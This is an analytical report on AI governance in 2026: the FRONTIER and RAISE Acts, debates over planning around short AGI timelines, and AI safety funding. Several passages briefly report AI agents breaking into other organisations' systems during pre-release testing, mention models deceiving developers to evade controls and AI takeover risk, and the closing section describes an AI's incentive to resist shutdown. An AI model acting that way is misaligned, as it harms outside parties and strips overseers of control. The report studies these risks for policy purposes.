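The bill would also give the commerce secretary a power that no AI safety institute has, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Rep. Jay Obernolte said AI was "advancing rapidly" and that he wanted regulation to keep pace, according to his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The power to stop internal use implies some expectation that an unreleased model could soon be dangerous enough to need it.

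In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard has become possible.

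### The case for legislating early

Laws take a long time to come into effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, five years and four months later. If the Commission had waited to propose the law until the breaches of summer 2026 and the process had taken as long, enforcement would have begun in late 2031, about a year after Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI. American states move faster, but New York's RAISE Act will still take effect about 19 months after the legislature first passed it.

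The value of a law written for AI models expected within a few years depends on how likely those models are to arrive in that time. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion by the end of 2028 and would prevent half the damage if a dangerous form of AGI arrived by then. A legislator who puts the chance of that arrival at 10 per cent should support the law if the damage would exceed $20 billion, but one who puts it at 1 per cent should do so only if the damage would exceed $200 billion. Two legislators could hold these different estimates even if they agreed on the median date for AGI, and so vote differently on the law.

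A supporter can add that passing an unnecessary law is a less serious mistake than failing to pass a necessary one, because legislators can repeal a law but cannot undo a catastrophe. This argument is much stronger for a reporting duty than for a ban on training, which could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years.

### Wrong targets and lock-in

Newsom's complaint about targeting large models looks weaker after the summer of 2026. The agents that attacked four organisations came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of developers that compute thresholds are meant to cover. Size was a reasonable guide to danger in these cases, but only a temporary one. Open models have been only months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, and efficiency gains will eventually bring those abilities below 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds to exempt models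 that had become ordinary, but not lower them to cover smaller models that had become dangerous.

The revenue tests create another gap. Safe Superintelligence had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A laboratory like that could train an extremely powerful model without becoming a "large" developer under the Californian or New York law or reaching the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers. Legislators chose revenue to protect small businesses, but a company that plans to go straight to superintelligence may have very little revenue until it is too late for the stricter rules to help.

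Critics also worry that early laws will lock in bad rules, such as tests that researchers later find useless or paperwork that only established companies can afford. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related objection that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal law rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because its outside assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to calculate either.

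So far, early AI rules have been easier to weaken than the lock-in argument implies. Trump revoked Biden's order after less than 15 months, New York cut its fines by 90% before they applied, Colorado replaced its law, and the EU proposed and passed its delay in about eight months. Companies had good reason to lobby for all these changes. Tightening a rule because models have become more dangerous may be much harder, since the same companies would probably oppose it.

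### AI as a normal technology

A deeper objection is that the forecasts behind these laws are wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Even if a model's test scores improve suddenly, a hospital still has to check that the model is reliable, change its own procedures and decide who is liable.

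Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety depends mainly on the model. The same model can write a marketing email or a fraudulent one, and often only the circumstances show which it is. They would put more effort into defences where attacks happen, such as better email filters and faster fixes for software flaws, and into ordinary engineering controls that limit what an AI system can access. They fear that policies designed for superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

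The agent incidents of 2026 partly support them. Known security measures, such as cutting a test system off from the internet, would probably have prevented the breaches, and nobody has reported a catastrophe. But some of the world's most knowledgeable AI developers failed to apply those measures well enough, and Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake in July. The breaches also happened before the systems were released, so slow adoption by hospitals and businesses did not protect the victims. The argument that society will have time to adapt is weaker when a system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

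The disagreement is smaller over the laws that passed. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty by collecting evidence, including through incident reports and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 provides for both. A legislator could support it as an early warning if they expect AGI in 2028, or as a way to find out which forecast is right if they expect decades of gradual change.

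But the incident rules may not require developers to report much of that evidence. Under the RAISE Act, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's systems during a test, injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage would probably not qualify. New York's legislators chose the reporting threshold with a later disaster in mind, and the first serious incidents fell below it.

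## The argument for planning around short timelines

People who try to prevent AI catastrophes have limited time and money, so they have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Many of them prepare for an early one even though they think a later one is more likely. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. There is a real chance that AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. If it does, each unit of effort will matter more, because few people will have had time to work on the problem.
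3. People should therefore act as if AGI will arrive within a few years.

This reasoning motivates many grants, research agendas and career changes in AI safety. Someone whose median date for AGI is 2040 can accept the argument, because it depends on the chance that AGI arrives early, not on the median date.

### Why scarce work counts for more

The argument predates the recent shift in forecasts. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for a world where AI came "soon", within 20 years, with work for a world where it came 20 to 70 years later. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period was much more likely.

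Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rose with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and one extra year would be worth ten times as much in the smaller field. The comparison has three terms:

value of work for "soon" / value of work for "later" = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how relevant today's work would be) × (total work done by the later date / total work done by the earlier one)

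The median estimates from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but their estimates implied that an extra year of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as one on the later case. The result was fragile, because individual estimates of the last term ranged from 1.4 to 30, which could put the answer anywhere from 0.5 to 10 with the other two terms unchanged.

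The first model also assumed that work done today doesn't attract more work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that anyone who makes the field 1 per cent larger now makes it 1 per cent larger permanently. The early case then loses its advantage, and the ratio falls to about 0.66. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

### The arithmetic of a plan

The general rule is to add up a plan's benefits over every possible timeline:

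value of a plan = sum of (probability × leverage × value at stake)

Leverage is how much the plan improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe if that timeline is correct. The value at stake is how good the future would then be.

Suppose a small organisation thinks AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years. It can take on an urgent project, such as better monitoring of today's models, or a slow one, such as founding a new research field. In the table, leverage is the amount of risk removed, in hundredths of a percentage point, and every future without a catastrophe counts as equally good.

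| Project | Leverage if AGI comes within 3 years (20%) | Leverage if it comes later (80%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, in a very neglected area | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Urgent, in a less neglected area | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

In the first row, the 20 per cent chance contributes 2.0 of the 2.8 points, and that 2.0 alone exceeds the slow project's total. In the second row, the same chance contributes only 0.6, and the slow project scores higher. The two projects score equally at a leverage of 4.

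The third step of the argument therefore doesn't follow for everyone, even if the first two are true. As more people take up urgent projects, the area becomes less neglected and each urgent project has less leverage. Once that leverage has fallen from 10 to 4, the next organisation would do as much good with the slow project as with an urgent one.

### How likely an early arrival is

Twenty per cent within three years is a fairly ordinary estimate in 2026. Metaculus forecasters put the chance higher, as does Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who gives a 28 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within three years at only about 10 per cent. At that figure, the urgent project in the first row is worth only slightly more than the slow one, 1.9 compared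 with 1.8.

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around either a short or a long timeline. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and their own ranges are wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median is 2038, and his interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

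Despite this uncertainty, Ord wants governments to hedge much more against early AI, by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the experts' range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

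### Whether effort matters more if AGI comes soon

Besides neglect, there are other reasons to expect work on short timelines to have high leverage. It is easier to see what will help, because the companies and models involved will probably be today's. The risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, may also be higher, so work could reduce it by more.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors describe as rough, argues that longer timelines have advantages too, such as more time for money and skills to compound. The effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

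That growth is less of an advantage than it looks. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, a donor's impact depends on their share of the field's total funding. If a donor's savings and the field's funding both grow sixfold, the donor can improve the odds only as much as before. Saving has an advantage if the donor's money grows faster than the field's, or if better uses for it appear. Forethought thinks such uses may well appear, because slower progress could leave a period when funders can pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research at a human level and are still under human control.

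More time should also bring better ideas about what to do. Researchers have analysed some plausible threats, including AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years, so a project chosen in 2026 may be aimed at the wrong problem.

### What survival is worth

A more original objection concerns the last term of the formula. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future is bad for some other reason, such as a dictatorship, and the risk of that may depend on when AI arrives. A Forethought note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. For each date, two Forethought researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, separately estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

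| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | United States, with a current leading company | Probably the United States | United States or China, about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Fastest | Slower | Probably slowest |
| Preparation | World much like today's | A decade of living with capable AI | Two decades of research and adaptation |
| Value, Mia's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
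| Value, Will's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each value is the product of four probabilities: that no tiny group takes control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that they do not lock in mistakes. For 2027, Mia's figures are 76, 97, 57 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 0.21. (Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, a little more than the published 0.14.)

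On these estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29 to 54 per cent more if the automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prepare for 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start work immediately could probably do that, but funders may not be able to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

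The note tentatively favours focusing on long timelines for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups. It argues that their work is wasted if AI takes over first, and that a takeover is probably less likely when there is more time to prepare. That higher risk on short timelines is, however, a reason for takeover researchers to focus on them.

The numbers deserve little weight. Mia's and Will's estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mainly because they disagree about how many people have values that are good enough. The low value for 2045 also depends heavily on the political judgement that a decisive Chinese lead would carry about a 50 per cent risk of extreme concentration of power, against 7 to 22 per cent for an American one. The authors admit that on another day they might have rated the 2027 future highest. But their basic objection, that an argument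 based only on neglect and risk is incomplete, doesn't depend on these numbers.

### Projects that need five years

The chance that AGI arrives before a project pays off reduces the project's expected value by the same proportion. Ord puts the chance of AGI within five years at one in five, so a book that takes five years to write, publish and have an influence keeps 80 per cent of its value. A common rule of thumb in the field, to avoid any project that will finish after one's median date for AGI, is therefore much too strict. Ord once decided against writing another book because there seemed to be too little time, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

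Even a 50 per cent reduction in a slow project's expected impact can be small compared with the differences between projects. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord points out that a slow project with ten times the impact of a faster one would still be far ahead. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, but a founder who looked only three years ahead might never have started it. He recommends that the field cover every plausible period while individuals specialise in the one that suits them.

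Successes such as Giving What We Can are a biased sample, since most new organisations never multiply their founders' efforts a thousandfold. Slow projects also do nothing for safety if AGI arrives in 2028, and somebody has to prepare for that possibility.

### How fast to spend

A funder has to decide what share of its money to spend each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a 2021 essay, tests the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending. In its model, a single donor starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If the donor has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donor benefits from whatever money is left; otherwise, everyone dies.

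| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050 | 3% a year at its peak |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines raise the best rate of spending, but not close to the fastest possible. A donor who expected AGI in ten years and spent 5 per cent of the remaining money each year would still have about 60 per cent of the original sum at the end of the decade, even without investment returns.

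The essay describes this as a toy model, which assumes that all donors act as one, that money turns into research instantly at any scale, and that only one extinction event is possible. The result depends most on how much value the model gives to leftover money. In an earlier draft, that value was zero, and the donor spent much faster, in some cases everything at once.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) also gives leftover money no value, and its rates are much higher. It models a funder that buys both research and influence over AI developers, and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The table shows roughly how much this funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

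| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near but more slowly if it is far away, because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The first efforts achieve little and later ones much more. A funder with decades left can save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short for that.

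The two models point in the same direction but differ on the amount, so a funder can't use either to settle whether 5 or 30 per cent is right. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It also assumed that the community's money was growing by 20 per cent a year, but money saved for a later crisis can be lost before the crisis comes. More than half of the $32 billion counted in the model belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the following month.

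### Plans that do not depend on the date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the field spends too much time on timelines. They believe a good plan should work whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040, and any plan that changes with every new model was poor from the start. They complain that people abandon promising projects and then lose months looking for quicker ones that turn out to be worse.

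Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022) gives some support to the argument for planning around short timelines. When a funder was unsure whether AGI would come soon or in the medium term, shifting its confidence by less than ten percentage points made little or no difference to the results of its best spending plan. Correcting a large mistake helped far more. A funder that moved from near-certainty in a 2039 median to near-certainty in a 2027 median, and changed its spending to match, raised its chance of success by 35 to 40 per cent. The gains were largest for funders that were wrongly confident in short timelines when safety was hard.

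A month's movement in Metaculus's median AGI forecast should rarely change anyone's plans, but a shift from 2070 to 2030 should. Even plans for a pause depend somewhat on the date, because a campaign that needs ten years to win over the public would be too late if AGI arrives in three.

### The cost of being wrong

A funder that spends 35 per cent of its remaining money each year will have about 27 per cent left after three years, not counting investment returns. If AGI then turns out to be 15 years away, the funder will have little left for the period when the work matters most.

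Staff can also burn out. Spencer Greenberg discussed a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes on 80,000 Hours' podcast. In it, 59 per cent reported burnout and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey does not show that short timelines were to blame, since insecure contracts and long hours cause burnout in other fields as well. But someone who works at a pace they can keep up for only two years risks burning out before the work is done.

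Failed forecasts can also damage the credibility of everyone who warns about AI. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that too much work on early AI would "look silly when the threat doesn't materialise on schedule" and make people less likely to heed later warnings. Something like this happened in 2025, before any prominent deadline had passed. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence", but the officials had judged it as a prediction of when AGI would arrive.

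That setback seems to have been temporary. About a year later, OpenAI's president announced the AGI era and members of the public demanded a slowdown. A lull of five or ten years could do more harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warns of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also blames talk of imminent AGI for making governments want the technology. That charge fits the history of the race in Washington better than it fits warnings that called for restraint.

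The formula should count lost credibility as negative leverage on long timelines. Suppose the urgent project in the example came with loud predictions that later failed, reducing its leverage in the later case from 1 to −0.5. Its value would drop from 2.8 to 1.6, the same as the slow project's.

Campaigners can avoid much of this harm by giving a range instead of a year. *AI 2027* described what its authors considered a plausible early scenario, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss its authors, and perhaps the wider field, if 2027 passes without incident. Yet Kokotajlo's own forecast implies a 73 per cent chance that expert-level AI will not have arrived by 2028.

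## Funding for AI safety

In March 2025, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, had not decided whether shorter timelines meant it should spend much faster. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "a central (and open) question" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). The organization reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that by September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in a single year, about six times as much as in 2024.

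The funder Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

### How much the largest funder gives

The most widely available figures, in the second column of the table, suggest that its AI safety funding grew from $46 million to $1 billion in three years, but they cover different things in different years.

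| $ millions | Figures from mixed sources | Funder's own total for technical safety, security and field-building | Funder's own total for technical safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46 | | |
| 2024 | 64 | 168 | 46 |
| 2025 | 409 | 351 | 157 |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,000 | more than 1,000 | |

The 46 and 64 in the second column are outside estimates from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counted only research on risks from advanced AI. The 409 comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide by the online grants platform Manifund, which added up all the public grants from two funds: $324 million from one for "navigating transformative AI" and $85 million from a more general one on global catastrophic risks. Funding doubled in 2025 by the funder's own measure, so the more than sixfold rise from 64 to 409 overstates the growth.

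The last column comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The number 46 appears twice by coincidence. Even the funder's broader measure may leave out some AI work, because its description doesn't mention policy. The governance team moved more than $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. It is unclear how much of that is included in the $351 million.

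The funder's forecast for its 2026 giving rose during the year. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically. On its spring hiring page, the funder expected to give around $1 billion to AI and biosecurity together. By September, the $1 billion forecast covered AI safety alone, and biosecurity had received more than $150 million in addition. In August, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

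Outsiders can't yet confirm most of this. By 1 November, the public lists for the same two funds showed about $287 million of grants for 2026, and Manifund notes that the lists omit some of the largest grants, including one of $160 million. Some grants also cover several years. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. If the funder counts such grants in full when it approves them, the money will reach researchers more slowly than the totals suggest.

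### Funding lagged behind the forecasts

Funding for AI safety did not always rise quickly when timelines shortened. Between 2022 and 2023, the Metaculus median forecast for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years closer. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which sorted Open Philanthropy's published grants in October 2024, found that the funder's technical grants, excluding evaluations of AI models, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and were heading for $11 million in 2024.

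Funding was weak across the field partly because FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year, and grantees had to return many later donations. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the collapse may have removed hundreds of millions of dollars a year of expected funding for AI safety and similar causes. The collapse does not explain why Open Philanthropy gave less, because a shortage of staff, not money, limited its AI safety teams.

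The same analysis of grants criticised the funder's priorities. Evaluations received 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical grants that the analysis found for 2024. Its author feared that this focus would teach people a lot about when dangerous AI systems emerge but would not stop anyone from building them.

Berger later put the year's total at roughly $50 million, of which about $25 million, or half, went to tests of AI agents. On those figures, other technical funding had fallen by closer to 60 per cent than 80 since 2022. He defended the tests, saying that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them. But he agreed that overall spending had been "too slow". He blamed a failed search for a senior hire, disappointing results from earlier technical grants, and his organisation's delay in noticing that better AI models were making safety research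 more productive.

### A team for short timelines

In 2025 the funder set up a team called Short Timelines Special Projects. It looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, before most of the people who matter have understood how fast AI is improving, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. Claire Zabel, who had run the funder's work on building up the field since 2018, leads it. Max Daniel, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is a senior programme officer. (Their staff profiles are Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* and Coefficient Giving's *Max Daniel*.)

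The team focuses less on grants than its colleagues do. It can also carry out research, recruit founders, bring together people working on related problems and invest in companies. Its existence is an unusually direct effect of beliefs about timelines, because a funder that still expected AGI in 2050 would have no use for such a team, however good current models were. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have publicly attributed any grants to the team, so outsiders cannot tell how much funding has resulted from it.

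The rest of the AI staff planned for a range of timelines. In late 2025 the leaders of the catastrophic-risk division were unsure how heavily they were already betting on short timelines, and one suggested task for a new chief of staff was to write a memo working this out.

Both of the funder's leaders say their expectations changed. In his letter of March 2026, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that he had begun each of the past few years half expecting progress to slow. Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president, wrote in September that her timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write software, the leading laboratories' revenue growth, and her own daily use of AI. Her shorter timelines then changed the grants. She also thought most of the work would be worth funding even if AGI were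 a long way off. If so, the forecast affects only how urgently that work is funded.

### Larger and faster grants

A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder agreed to give $10 million towards an institute he is founding to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk division has ever made date from 2026.

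The funder has also started to look for people to fund instead of waiting for applications. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that shorter timelines had pushed the staff towards identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping to start an organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reading proposals, and the team closed a call for proposals to free up time for it.

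Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, applies this approach on a larger scale. Besides a public call for founders, it has talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months
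- $20 million to $200 million or more for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record

A founder whose idea is going well can move up after three months. To work this quickly, the funder doesn't promise to answer every applicant.

The training organisation BlueDot Impact offers rapid grants of up to $20,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants in total, nearly all of them that year. The average grant was about $7,200.

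Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, lets several donors share the cost of the same projects. Its founder, Habryka (2026), explains in *Lightcone Commons* that each donor ranks the projects, or the expert evaluators, they want to support. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $5 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000, so the first gives about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. No donor can veto another's grant. Between rounds, invited grantmakers can pay a project immediately and recover the money from the next round.

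Habryka planned a round every three months and expected $15–25 million in the first. The platform now expects about $45 million from that round and aims to hold rounds monthly. By 1 November, it had not published the first round's results.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the older sources of small grants, has closed. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, many of them to individuals with untested ideas. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the decision in August 2026, gives several reasons: other funders had entered the field, the managers had more valuable things to do, and grants to individuals and companies created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. Most of the fund's remaining $3.7 million went to existing applicants,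 mainly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head.

Shorter timelines explain only some of this reorganisation. Oehlsen and Muehlhauser both cite them, but Habryka justifies his platform mainly by the difficulty of finding and judging good projects, which would be a problem regardless of when AGI arrives.

### Other funders and the total

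The figures below are Manifund's estimates for AI safety, some of them rough.

| $ millions | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
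| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

The total includes some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot passes the money on. Two of the largest entries for 2026 are also uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, once published a target of $200 million for 2026. It has since removed the page, though it still expects a substantially bigger year.

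The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, appears to have nearly doubled its giving in 2026. The increase seems to have come mainly from Moskovitz, who contributed for the first time and provided $29 million of the main round. Tallinn provided $34 million, about what the fund had recommended in all of 2025.

Public money for outside researchers is modest by comparison. The Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute pools more than £27 million from government, charities, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security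 of AI agents.

All the philanthropic funding in the table comes to about $1 for every $430 that the five largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026, or less than a day of their investment. The ratio was about $1 to $670 in 2025, so safety funding has been growing faster than capital spending, though from a much smaller base. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the imbalance because most data centres serve ordinary customers, a research salary costs far less than a building full of chips, and the funding total leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies.

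### Expected wealth as a cause

Shorter timelines may not explain all of the increase in AI safety funding, because Coefficient Giving's grants for global health grew even faster. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient Giving later raised this to $1 billion. That is an almost sixfold increase, compared with a threefold one for AI safety, and shorter AI timelines are not an obvious reason to give more to global health.

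The funder explained that it expected much more giving in future from Good Ventures and other donors. It could therefore afford to spend more now and wanted to build up charities that new donors could support later. Oehlsen gives the same reason for AI safety, alongside shorter timelines. The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund relies even more heavily on expected giving. It cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to the amount people intend to give, and argues that there are too few organisations to use the money.

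This is a bet on the value of shares in AI companies and the generosity of the people who own them, and someone who expects AGI in 2045 could still make it. But new wealth does not explain why the funder would shorten its investigations or want results within two or three years. The evidence suggests that expected wealth accounts for much of the growth in funding, and that shorter timelines did more to change the speed of funding and the choice of projects.

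Funders could also spend more because there was more to fund. FAR.AI, a research charity founded in 2022, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Few organisations could have used such a sum well in 2022.

### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, and Moskovitz also gives money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. If he lost his fortune or changed his mind, much of the field would be in trouble, as FTX's grantees were in 2022.

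Concentrated funding also delays grants. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars went unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and asked why the funder did not pay them. Muehlhauser answered that some groups chose to seek other donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet his team's standard, and others were waiting for someone to have time to evaluate them. The groups still waiting for evaluation support Alexander's complaint, because in a field with several large funders they would not have to wait for one of them to hire.

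New donors are making the field a little less dependent on any single donor. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen people, none of whom dominates. But the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round admitted that having more than one donor had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects the evaluators had recommended did not go ahead.

Many of the new donors also have a financial interest in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it has a reason to avoid funding work that might lead to costly regulation of the company. Employees who give away shares in their own laboratory have a similar incentive. Astralis has responded by refusing money from major AI companies and their staff. When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI company, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it does not profit from the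 policies its grantees recommend.

Conflicts of interest from personal ties are harder to remove than those from fees. When the Long-Term Future Fund sent money through Lightcone Commons, a platform founded by one of the fund's own managers, the platform waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader who welcomed the waiver pointed out that fees were the lesser problem, because in such a small field many grant recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who award the grants. Faster approval makes these ties riskier, because a grantmaker with 12 days to decide will find it easiest to trust someone they already know.

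## How alignment research moved toward near-term empirical work

Much of this money pays for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2020, one of the field's oldest organisations was still trying to work out from first principles how to build an AI that people could trust. By December 2026, safety teams at the largest laboratories were mostly running experiments on commercial language models, and at least one team favoured work that would produce useful results within 18 months.

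### Two ways to study an AI that resists shutdown

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. A theorist would define a capable agent mathematically and look for a design that provably leaves people able to switch it off. A proof would cover every system that fits the definition, including ones nobody has built yet.

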